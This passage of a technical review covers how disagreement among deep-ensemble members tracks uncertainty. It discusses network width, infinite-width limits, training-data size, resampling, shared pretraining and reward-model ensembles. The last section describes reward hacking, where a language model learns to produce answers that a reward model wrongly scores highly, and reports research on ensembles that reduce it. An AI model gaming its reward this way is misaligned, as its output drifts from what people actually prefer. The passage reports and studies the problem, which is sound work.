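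Differences within a random group don't cancel exactly, but as groups grow, their averages approach the same expected prediction. If individual predictions have variance v, the averages of independent groups of M members have variance v/M. Kirsch showed this with ten groups of small networks trained on four points from a sine curve. As the groups grew from one network to 64, disagreement between them fell steadily, even in the gaps between training points. The same happened with random forests, each of which averages many decision trees.

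In a larger test, Kirsch trained 24 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them in seven ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups got larger, their mutual information on SVHN's house numbers fell, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly declined. Averaging within groups was only part of the cause, because the number of groups also fell. If disagreement is measured by variance, comparing two single networks instead of 24 would nearly halve its expected value, even with no averaging. Two groups also give a noisier estimate, which could lower the AUROC. The sine-curve test avoided this problem because it always used ten groups.

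Kirsch hypothesizes that something similar happens inside a wide network, whose layers combine the outputs of many units. To test whether width reduces disagreement, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on MNIST. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many in each layer. The table gives the average mutual information on digits and on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing, and the AUROC for telling the two apart.

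| Width | Mutual information, digits (nats) | Mutual information, clothing (nats) | Clothing ÷ digits | AUROC, mutual information (%) | AUROC, ensemble entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| ×2 | 0.0305 | 0.225 | 7.4 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| ×4 | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| ×8 | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| ×32 | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
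| ×64 | 0.0104 | 0.114 | 11.0 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| ×128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 84.8 | 85.1 |

Disagreement on clothing halved between the narrowest and widest networks, while accuracy on digits stayed between 98.0 and 98.7 percent. Detection still improved slightly, because disagreement on digits fell by a factor of four and clothing stood out more in relative terms. Keeping the threshold chosen for the narrow networks would probably cause the wide ones to miss more clothing, but resetting it would avoid that loss. A lower level of disagreement is therefore not evidence that disagreement ranks inputs less well.

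The improvement may not extend to harder data. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained similar networks on CIFAR-10 and found that detection got much worse as width increased.

Disagreement was also high on Dirty-MNIST, a dataset of noisy, ambiguous digits. It averaged 0.183 nats for the narrowest networks and 0.081 for the widest. At every width, members disagreed about these ambiguous digits almost as much as about the unfamiliar images of clothing.

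### Can a single wide network be split into members?

If a wide network contains an averaged ensemble, it might be possible to separate the members. Kirsch took one MNIST network of width ×64 and learned ten masks for it without changing its weights. Each mask kept some rows and columns of every weight matrix and removed the rest. The training objective rewarded masks that differed from one another and left a network with low training loss.

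The ten smaller networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of width ×64. Their disagreement detected clothing about as well as that of an ensemble of narrower networks. But the entropy of their averaged prediction was a worse detector than the entropy of the undivided network's prediction.

This shows that one wide network contains parts that can perform the task and disagree. It is weaker evidence that the network was averaging those parts before anyone separated them, because the search looked for masks that differed. Kirsch likewise describes the result as consistent with the hypothesis but not proof of it.

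For pretrained image models, Kirsch used a simpler method that needs no new training. These models compute features for a grid of image regions and average them before choosing a class. Without the averaging step, each region produces its own class prediction, so a 7 × 7 grid produces 49. Kirsch used disagreement between regions to decide which predictions to reject on a new set of ImageNet photographs. For three ResNet-type models, this generally gave higher accuracy on the accepted images than rejecting by the original model's entropy, but worse calibration, and Kirsch calls the overall results mixed. Regions can also disagree because they show different things, such as a dog in one and only grass in another, even in a familiar photograph.

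### Do infinitely wide networks agree completely?

Kirsch connects the hypothesis to neural tangent kernel theory and states that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function regardless of their random initialisation. This conflicts with the formula in the section on random initialisation, in which every member keeps part of its initial function even at infinite width.

The scale of the last layer's starting weights determines whether the starting function shrinks as the network gets wider. Suppose the last layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of n hidden units, where each output has typical size 1 and each weight is random with mean zero.

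- If the weights have standard deviation 1/√n, the sum has variance n × 1/n = 1 at every width. This is the scaling in tangent kernel theory.
- If they have standard deviation 1/n, the sum has variance n × 1/n² = 1/n. At a width of 10,000, the starting output has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a family of scalings for the starting weights and learning rate of fully connected networks. They proved that any scaling under which training is stable and changes the function has one of two infinite-width limits. In the kernel limit, the hidden features do not change during training. In the feature-learning limit, the features change, the starting function is zero everywhere, and the trained function is the same for every random start.

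The starting function must vanish because training coordinates the hidden units. Each unit moves in the direction that reduces the loss given its outgoing weight, so the effects on the output add up instead of cancelling. If n units each change by about 1 and the outgoing weights have size 1/√n, the output changes by about √n, which grows without limit. Weights of size 1/n keep the change near 1, but they also make the random starting output vanish. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes the same choice for the scaling that allows the most feature learning, where the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1/n in the last layer and 1/√n in the intermediate layers. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) builds on the same convergence result.

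Kirsch's conclusion is correct for the feature-learning limit but not for the tangent kernel limit in general. The idea of internal averaging also fits the feature-learning limit, because weights of size 1/n make the output an average over hidden units, and its random variation disappears as the number of units grows. If the weights are of size 1/√n instead, the sum keeps its variation. Dern and colleagues' random-feature models also lose their disagreement at infinite width, but because their trainable weights start at exactly zero.

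According to Yang and Hu, the default initialisation leads to the kernel limit, provided that the learning rate falls as width grows to keep training stable. An ordinary deep ensemble should therefore keep some disagreement from its starting functions, no matter how wide its networks are. The MNIST results are compatible with this, since disagreement on clothing levelled off at about 0.11 nats between ×32 and ×128 width. But the experiment didn't separate the sources of disagreement, so the plateau could have another cause.

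Two ensembles with the same very wide architecture, trained on the same data, could therefore show considerable disagreement or almost none, depending on how the last layer is scaled. Yang and Hu observe that the feature-learning limit is incompatible with any Bayesian interpretation, since its members all compute the same function instead of forming a distribution. Their agreement on an unfamiliar input is not evidence that the data determine the answer there. The theorem assumes a fixed sequence of training examples, so members that see the data in different orders could still learn different functions.

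### How wide is wide enough?

Disagreement can become small at widths that people use in practice. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image and language networks of many widths with the feature-learning scaling. In most experiments, the networks saw each example only once or a few times. The variance across random starts fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, and wide networks had nearly the same average loss and nearly the same outputs on individual test examples.

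The width required depended on the task. About 128 channels per layer were enough for one pass through CIFAR-5m, a dataset of five million small images. ImageNet needed about 512 for four passes, and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text needed about 4,000 for one. On the harder tasks, differences between widths grew with longer training. Vyas and colleagues did not see the same consistency with the tangent kernel scaling. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) shows theoretically that, in two-layer and deep linear networks, stronger feature learning brings predictions closer to the infinite-width limit. On this evidence, learning features can make members more alike, even though it gives them more ways to differ.

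Label noise weakened the effect of width. When Vyas and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on 50,000 images, half of which had noisy labels, the variance was much larger than with clean labels, and wide networks still differed. All these measurements used test examples from the training distribution. The infinite-width theorem applies to every fixed input, including OOD ones, but it doesn't guarantee that predictions converge as quickly on OOD inputs.

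Vyas and colleagues also found that a large ensemble of narrow networks performed worse than one wide network. That differs from Dern and colleagues' theorem, under which the two would make identical predictions. In networks that learn features, a narrow network's expected squared difference from a very wide one therefore has two parts:

expected squared difference = variance across members + (average prediction − wide network's prediction)²

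Suppose narrow networks predict 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the wide network predicts 0.5. The variance among the narrow networks is 0.01, but their expected squared difference from the wide network is 0.05. The variance doesn't measure most of the effect of adding capacity, because all the narrow networks are wrong in the same direction. Dern and colleagues' interpretation of variance as sensitivity to capacity, which is exact for their models, is therefore only partly right for these networks.

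### Mixing architectures and training methods

Members with different architectures can converge to different functions, even if each architecture has a single limit. Suppose half an ensemble's members are straight lines through the origin and half are functions with period 1, and all of them fit a label of 1 at x = 1. At x = 4, every linear member predicts 4 and every periodic member predicts 1. The members of each half agree with each other, but the whole ensemble has a variance of 2.25. In general, the variance of a mixed ensemble is the average variance within each architecture plus the variance between the architectures' average predictions. Making the networks wider may remove the variance within each architecture without removing the variance between them.

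In Bayesian terms, mixing architectures widens the prior over functions. This increases disagreement only where the architectures extrapolate differently. If half the members extrapolate linearly and half periodically, the two halves still agree at x = 1 and wherever else their functions meet.

To find out how much real models differ, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, collected 82 image classifiers. They paired each with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and, for the main comparison, kept only models with accuracies between 74 and 78 percent, so that differences in skill would not dominate. They then counted the test images that exactly one model in a pair classified correctly. This share rose as the second model differed from the first in more fundamental ways, in the following order:

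1. only the random start;
2. training settings such as the learning rate and weight decay;
3. the architecture;
4. the training objective, for example learning to recognise altered copies of the same image instead of predicting labels;
5. the training dataset.

The models also learned different features. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the features of two models and counted how many a linear classifier needed to reach 76 percent accuracy, starting with the most diverse. The classifier needed an average of 2,304 features for pairs that differed only in their random start, 2,057 for pairs with different training settings, 1,392 for pairs with different architectures, and 512 for pairs with different training datasets.

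Combining two dissimilar models can give much higher accuracy than either model alone. A ResNet-50 was 76.5 percent accurate, and ALIGN, a model that learned from images and their captions, was 75.5 percent accurate without training on ImageNet's labels. Together they reached 83.4 percent. Models trained on different datasets also specialised in different groups of classes. CLIP, also trained on images and text, did better on man-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models with different architectures specialised somewhat too, but not by groups of classes.

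These results show that mixed ensembles are more diverse on familiar data, but they cover only ordinary ImageNet test images, so they leave open whether mixed ensembles are better at detecting unfamiliar data. A detector needs disagreement to rise more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If mixing architectures added equally to the disagreement on every image, it would increase diversity without changing the AUROC. If it added more on difficult familiar images, it would cause more false alarms.

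Mixed ensembles can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the input. Some architectures are systematically more confident than others, which raises mutual information even when all members choose the same class. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to adjust every model's confidence before combining the models to get the best accuracy. A detector based on mutual information would need a similar adjustment, and one fitted to familiar images might not work on unfamiliar ones. When members are trained on different datasets, an image may be unfamiliar to one member and common in another's training data. "Out-of-distribution" then has no single meaning for the ensemble, and the members' disagreement partly reflects differences between their training sets.

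Different architectures can also share a bias. In Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR experiment, all four architectures relied on the digit because it was an easy feature in the training data.

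## How does the amount of training data change disagreement?

Under exact Bayesian inference, more training data should on average reduce disagreement, but only at inputs the new data are informative about. Trained ensembles follow this pattern only partly. In some experiments, networks trained on very little data disagreed less than networks trained on more, and their disagreement detected out-of-distribution (OOD) images less well than guessing would.

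### What more data should do

The textbook account, as given in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), is that the posterior concentrates around the best parameters as the training set grows, under appropriate conditions. Members drawn from it then become more alike. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024), there is a proof of a related result for mutual information. Let Y be the unknown label at an input x, and Y′ the label of a new training example at x′. Then

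disagreement at x before seeing Y′ − expected disagreement at x afterwards = I(Y; Y′)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two labels, which measures how much learning one would reduce the model's uncertainty about the other. It is never negative, so disagreement cannot rise on average. If the label at x′ carries no information about the label at x, the mutual information is zero and the new example does not change the disagreement at x.

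The average weights each label by its probability under the model, and an improbable label can increase disagreement. For example, the earlier functions g and h give label 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 everywhere. If the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of g, the mutual information is 0.15 nats. Observing a 1 lowers it to 0.02, but observing a 0 makes the odds even and raises it to 0.37. The model gives 0 a probability of only 18 percent, so the expected mutual information after one observation is 0.08.

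In a linear model, more training data can reduce disagreement about one weight and not another. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the labels have a noise variance of 1. If all n observations are at (1, 0), the variance of w₁ falls to 1/(1 + n) and the variance of w₂ stays at 1, so the posterior variance of f(1, 2) is 1/(1 + n) + 4.

| Observations at (1, 0) | Variance at (1, 0) | Variance at (3, 0) | Variance at (1, 2) |
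|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.01 |

The variance at (1, 2) never falls below 4, however many observations there are at (1, 0). More data still makes (1, 2) easier to detect, because the ratio of its variance to the variance at the training input rises from 5 to 401. At (3, 0), this ratio stays at 9.

Real training sets rarely leave a direction completely uncovered, and slight coverage is enough to make the members agree if there are many examples. Suppose half of the observations are at (1, 0.1) and half at (1, −0.1). The variance of the members' predictions at (1, 2) falls from about 2 after 100 observations to about 0.04 after 10,000, although the nearest training inputs are still 1.9 away. The members agree there because they all assume that the function is linear.

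*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) points out the equivalent for neural networks. If we approximate a network as linear in its weights, the variance stays at its prior value for any input whose gradients are orthogonal to those of all the training examples.

### Trends in trained networks

Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing subsets of their training data and measured average disagreement on a fixed test set. Disagreement mostly fell as a power of the training set size for deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and posterior sampling. For dropout networks trained on CIFAR-10, disagreement on corrupted images also followed a power law. But the rate of decline varied unpredictably with design choices, and disagreement rose with more data in dropout networks trained with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss.

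More training data does not always reduce disagreement, even on familiar inputs. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small transformers that predict text one byte at a time. They measured disagreement by how much the loss fell when they pooled the members' predictions. Beyond about 25 bytes of training text per parameter, more text barely changed disagreement on held-out text.

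### The hole at small training sets

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) departs most clearly from the textbook account. Fellaji and Pennerath first trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Disagreement on the test set rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 images, then fell as it grew further. With large training sets, members disagreed more on images the ensemble misclassified than on those it classified correctly, but with small training sets they disagreed about equally on both.

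They then varied network width as well as training set size, using ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and single networks of the same kind with Monte Carlo dropout. For every combination, they measured the average mutual information on familiar test images and the AUROC of mutual information for detecting OOD images.

On MNIST, as expected, disagreement fell at every network width as the training set grew. Disagreement was higher on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing than on digits at every combination of network width and training set size, although for deep ensembles the difference shrank as the networks widened.

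On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few images disagreed very little, although Fellaji and Pennerath had expected them to disagree the most. They call this the epistemic uncertainty hole. Wider networks needed more training data to reach their peak disagreement. This happened with both deep ensembles and dropout.

Detection also failed at some sizes. With SVHN's house numbers as the OOD images, AUROC fell below 50 percent in two opposite corners of the grid:

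- large networks with little data, where the hole is;
- small networks with much data.

In both corners, members tended to disagree less on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for this in the second corner, where small networks were trained on plentiful data. That much data may leave small networks almost no room to differ, so the ensemble members would agree on all inputs. This alone would not make them agree more on house numbers.

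With large training sets, wide networks detected out-of-distribution inputs well, and better than narrow ones did. Kirsch's conclusion from this paper that width harms detection therefore applies only to small training sets.

### Possible explanations

Members trained on very little data may each make low-confidence predictions, which would limit how far they can disagree. With ten classes, members whose predictions have an average entropy of 2.2 nats can have a mutual information of at most 0.10 nats, however different their starting weights were.

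Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues tested part of this idea in their follow-up paper. They trained fully connected networks on nested subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using features from a pretrained network as inputs for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table shows how often, in percent, moving to the next larger training set lowered the average mutual information.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
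|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 88 | 42 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | 92 | 77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing | 78 | 55 | 38 |

Label smoothing pushes every member towards the same uniform prediction, and it made the expected decline much less common, so flattening each member's predictions can create or deepen a hole. But this doesn't establish that members trained with the ordinary loss are unsure enough to explain the original hole.

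Another possible cause is weight decay, which removed all disagreement in the earlier linear example. When Fellaji and colleagues trained without it, the deep ensembles' average mutual information on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.10 to 0.16, but it still did not follow the expected trend as the amount of training data changed. Weight decay may therefore make the hole deeper, but it isn't the only cause.

Fellaji and colleagues prove that disagreement under the exact posterior cannot rise on average, and they conclude that a rise must come from poor approximation of the posterior, in particular from the randomness of training. This does not quite follow, because the theorem averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictive distribution. In the example with g and h, if the true function is h, a 0 comes up 90 percent of the time, and one observation raises the expected mutual information from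 0.15 to 0.33 nats. Disagreement can therefore also rise under an exact posterior if the prior is badly chosen.

Neither paper compared the ensembles with nearly exact sampling on the same images, which would directly test whether the approximation is the cause. Rosso and colleagues did run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a small network with a two-dimensional dataset, and disagreement fell steadily as the training set grew from 100 to a million points. This result is consistent with the approximation being the cause, but the task was far easier than CIFAR-10.

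The length of training may also matter. Fellaji and Pennerath trained every network on a given dataset for the same number of passes through its data. At a fixed batch size, a network with 500 images gets a hundredth as many weight updates as one with 50,000. Some members trained on little data may therefore have stopped closer to their starting functions, whose predictions are often spread widely over the classes. Neither paper separated the effect of the number of updates from the effect of the number of images.

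Explanations based on width, such as averaging inside a large network, could account for part of the hole, but they do not explain why disagreement rises when a network of fixed size gets more data. Training with a loss that makes each member favour a different class largely restored the expected trend. Changing the training objective can therefore counteract the hole, but this result does not show what caused it.

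### Random seeds and resampled data

To find out how much a deep ensemble misses because its members share one training set, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, made many altered copies of a training set and trained several networks with different seeds on each copy. The mutual information among all these networks splits as in Kirsch's ensemble of ensembles, with one group for each copy of the data:

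total disagreement = disagreement due to resampling + disagreement due to seeds

The seed part is the average disagreement within a copy, and the resampling part is the disagreement between the copies' average predictions.

The usual way to make such copies is the bootstrap, the resampling method used in bagging. In their main experiments, Jain and Bates instead gave every example a random weight, so each network was still trained on all the data. For CIFAR-10, they trained 25 ResNet-18 networks on each of 25 copies and compared them with an ordinary deep ensemble of 25 networks. They repeated the experiment with 5 percent and 25 percent of the training images. The ratios in the table are slopes of lines fitted across the test images.

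| Share of CIFAR-10 used | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation, deep ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 1.26 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Seeds accounted for most of the disagreement at every training set size. Even with 5 percent of the data, resampling contributed only about a sixth of the total. Its true share is probably a little lower, because an average over 25 networks contains a twenty-fifth of the variance due to seeds, which adds roughly 0.04 to each ratio in the first column of results. The ratios don't show whether total disagreement rose or fell with more data.

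Seeds mattered less on other tasks. The ratio of the resampling part to the seed part was 0.30 on ImageNet, 0.37 for a language model fine-tuned to classify news articles, and 0.66 on 900 photographs of skin lesions. For the skin lesions, Jain and Bates trained only a small network on top of fixed, pretrained features.

Jain and Bates present these results as a justification for deep ensembles. They prove that, with enough data, the total disagreement among networks trained on resampled data matches the Bayesian mutual information, and their experiments show that deep ensembles capture most of that total. However, the proof assumes that the training data determine a single best set of weights and that training finds it almost exactly. Under that assumption, disagreement due to seeds would be negligible, but it was the larger part of the total in every experiment. The measurements help show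 where disagreement comes from, but the theorem does not show that disagreement due to seeds matches the Bayesian mutual information.

### Why resampling adds little, and what it costs

The table implies that an ensemble would disagree about 13 percent more than an ordinary deep ensemble if each member had its own seed and its own reweighted copy of CIFAR-10. With 25 percent of the data, it would disagree slightly less. The seeds already make the networks differ, and changing the data adds little. Changing only the data order adds even less. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' language models, it raised disagreement by about 4 percent over changing the starting weights alone.

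Resampling is more useful when training always reaches the same solution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that bagging is a good source of diversity for models with a convex loss, where seeds make no difference. The skin-lesion networks were closer to this case because their features were fixed. The same calculation implies that resampling would roughly double their disagreement.

Jain and Bates measured disagreement only on ordinary test sets, not on OOD inputs. Resampling would help even less on OOD inputs in the linear example. If the members start from random weights with variance 1 and train without weight decay on n noisy labels at (1, 0), different seeds give their predictions a variance of 4 at (1, 2), and resampling the labels adds only about 1/n. Every resample contains only the input (1, 0), so none gives any information about w₂. Similarly, no resample of Shah and colleagues'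 images contains a zero above a truck, so members trained on different resamples could still all rely on the digit.

Resampling also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, random weights reduced the members' average accuracy from 83 to 80 percent. An ensemble trained on one reweighted copy was 88 percent accurate, compared with 89 percent for an ordinary deep ensemble. On ImageNet, the members' accuracy fell from 55 to 51 percent and the ensemble's from 59 to 55.

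The ordinary bootstrap, which leaves some examples out, raised the ratio of disagreement from resampling to disagreement from the seed on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.24. It also made networks trained on the same bootstrap copy of the data disagree more than members of a deep ensemble trained on all the data. Some of the extra diversity from bagging therefore comes from training each member on fewer distinct examples.

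*Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) reports that bagging improved accuracy less than random starting weights did. To find out why, the paper tested networks trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about as many as a bootstrap sample contains, but without the duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the missing images were the main problem. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also reports that bagged ensembles did worse in every experiment.

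*Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples in each bootstrap sample and still found no benefit from bagging over simpler ensembles. This would be expected if resampling the data adds little to disagreement.

A small resampling part can still matter for the accuracy of the ensemble's average prediction. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) divides each member's error into a part due to noisy training labels, which all members share, and a part due to the random training procedure. Averaging more members reduces only the second part. If the label part has a variance of 0.01 and the training part 0.09, the labels cause a tenth of one member's variance but half of the variance of a nine-member average. The members' disagreement doesn't measure the label part, because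 it is the same for all of them.

The paper's remedy is to train a normal deep ensemble on all the data, keep its predictions, and then repeat a small part of each member's training on new data to estimate the missing variance. This avoids the loss of accuracy because the retrained members contribute only to the uncertainty estimate.

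## What happens when members share pretraining or features?

Ensemble members that start from one pretrained network usually disagree less than members trained from separate random starts. Pretraining fits a network to a large general dataset, and fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Pretraining takes a lot of compute, so people who want an ensemble often pretrain once and fine-tune several copies. The copies begin with identical features, so they can differ only because of a newly added output layer, the order of the data, and random steps in training such as dropout.

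In the earlier linear example, training on (1, 0) left each member's w₂ at its own random starting value, so the members disagreed at (1, 2). Suppose instead that pretraining has given every member the weights (0.3, 0.8). Fine-tuning moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.8, so every member predicts 2.6 at (1, 2). The members are all correct if pretraining learned the right value of w₂, and otherwise they all make the same error.

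Real fine-tuned networks also tend to stay close together. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) generally found no barrier of higher loss between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, so the two share a loss basin. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) reports that this limits the diversity of fine-tuned ensembles. Exploring the basin more widely improved the ensembles, but leaving it made them worse because the members lost the benefits of pretraining.

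Fine-tuned members don't always end up in the same basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning a pretrained network on language tasks may lead to a small set of basins, and that networks in the same basin tended to generalise similarly when the type of text changed. Fine-tuned members can also disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, as four vision transformers did in work by Turkoglu and colleagues.

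Still, Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) report in *Asymmetric Duos* that ensembling helps less after fine-tuning than after training from scratch. They paired a large fine-tuned image classifier with a much smaller one that had its own pretraining. This added only 10 to 20 percent to the computation and improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates, including on shifted images. The partners differed in architecture as well as pretraining, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that, when task data are scarce, differences in pretraining make better ensembles than differences in fine-tuning.

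### Several heads on one frozen network

A design that needs less compute freezes the pretrained network and trains several output heads on top of it. The frozen network turns an input x into features φ(x), and each head receives only those features. If an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, each head makes the same prediction for both images. The heads therefore disagree exactly as much on the unfamiliar image as on the familiar one, however they are trained.

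Where the features do differ, the heads could disagree, but ordinary training does little to make them disagree. For a linear head with a small penalty on its weights, the usual classification loss has a single minimum, so all heads converge to the same function from any initialization. Heads with a hidden layer can converge to different functions, but they still share their features, labels and loss.

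*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* tested such heads on spiking networks, whose units communicate by discrete pulses. The networks learned to classify land use in satellite images. To make the heads differ, the researchers blurred about 30 percent of the training images and used a new loss:

loss = classification loss on clear images − 0.3 × disagreement on blurred images

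Blur was chosen because separately trained networks already disagreed on blurred images. Among five such networks, mutual information, which measures their disagreement, rose from 0.023 on clear images to 0.288 on heavily blurred ones.

The table shows how well mutual information detected OOD images when the frozen network was a transformer. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR@95, in percent. FPR@95 is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. UCM and AID are other collections of aerial images. "Near" images show land uses that overlap with the training classes, and "far" images show land uses that do not.

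| Ensemble | UCM | AID | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks, five heads each, ordinary loss | 93.3 / 33.8 | 94.4 / 28.4 | 90.5 / 40.3 | 92.0 / 44.6 |
| Three networks, five heads each, new loss | 96.0 / 25.8 | 96.5 / 20.5 | 92.5 / 36.9 | 94.5 / 30.7 |
| One network, five heads, new loss | 94.7 / 21.9 | 94.9 / 21.6 | 88.3 / 47.4 | 90.4 / 39.1 |
| Five separate networks | 95.2 / 22.4 | 95.6 / 22.5 | 90.5 / 35.2 | 93.7 / 40.3 |

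With three networks, the new loss raised AUROC by two to three percentage points on all four sets, enough for the ensemble to outperform five separate networks on AUROC. Its FPR@95 was still worse than theirs on two of the sets. On a convolutional network, the AUROC gains were at most 1.3 points, and FPR@95 on the near images worsened from 36.0 to 39.5 percent.

The best ensemble in the table still contains three separately trained networks. When all five heads shared one network, AUROC was lower on every set than with five separate networks, by up to 3.3 points. This is consistent with shared features limiting how usefully the heads can disagree, but the test doesn't isolate that cause.

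Low-rank adapters are a compromise between sharing fixed features and training separate networks. They are small trainable matrices added to the layers of a frozen network, so each member can alter the features as well as the output. Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *ST-LoRA*, found that adapters on one frozen network were competitive with a full-weight ensemble at detecting OOD images of crops. But that ensemble consisted of snapshots from a single training run, which tend to be less diverse than independently trained networks, so the result doesn't show that adapters can replace separate training.

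### Reward models with different pretraining seeds

The most direct test of shared pretraining comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. As its scores rise, its answers become less like those people compared, so the reward model has to score increasingly unfamiliar text. If the reward model wrongly gives some kind of unfamiliar answer a high score, the language model learns to produce that kind, which researchers call reward hacking.

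Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether an ensemble of reward models prevents reward hacking. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries faithful to their source.

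Comparing reward models requires some care. In the standard method, the probability that people prefer answer 2 to answer 1 is

σ(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference matters. One member could therefore score every answer to a prompt five points higher than another member does, although both rank the answers identically. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this spurious disagreement by adding a small penalty on (r₁ + r₂)² to the loss.

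On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, the 25 models were about equally accurate. The largest ones matched human preferences on 71.4 percent of summary pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then moved away from that distribution by generating n answers to each prompt and selecting the one each reward model scored highest. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which two of the largest models ranked the same answer first.

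| Answers to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 86.0 | 81.2 | 50 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 63.5 | 53.6 | 12.5 |
| 32 | 49.7 | 32.3 | 46.6 | 34.5 | 3.1 |

Agreement would fall as n increases in any case, because there are more answers to choose from, so the comparison between columns is more informative. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed less often at every n than models that shared a seed, although they had the same architecture and preference data. They still agreed far more often than chance.

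Shared pretraining also made errors harder to detect. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining as that model scored those summaries 0.25 lower on average, and models with different pretraining scored them 0.53 lower. Averaging over members with the same pretraining would therefore correct less of the inflated score than averaging over members with different pretraining.

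Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used each ensemble's average score to choose from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue answers. The next table shows the percentage of chosen answers that a larger reward model scored higher than one from the original language model.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Ensemble with shared pretraining | Ensemble with separate pretraining |
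|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, to judge the answers chosen by the largest reward models. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. On summaries but not on dialogue, ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did significantly better than those whose members shared pretraining.

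Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average, which penalises answers the members disagree about, but this added little. For the separately pretrained ensembles on summaries, it raised the win rate from 72.1 to 73.1 percent at the smallest size and lowered it from 90.0 to 89.5 percent at the largest. Most of the benefit of ensembling seems to come from averaging out individual members' errors, as it did in Xia and Bouganis's image experiments.

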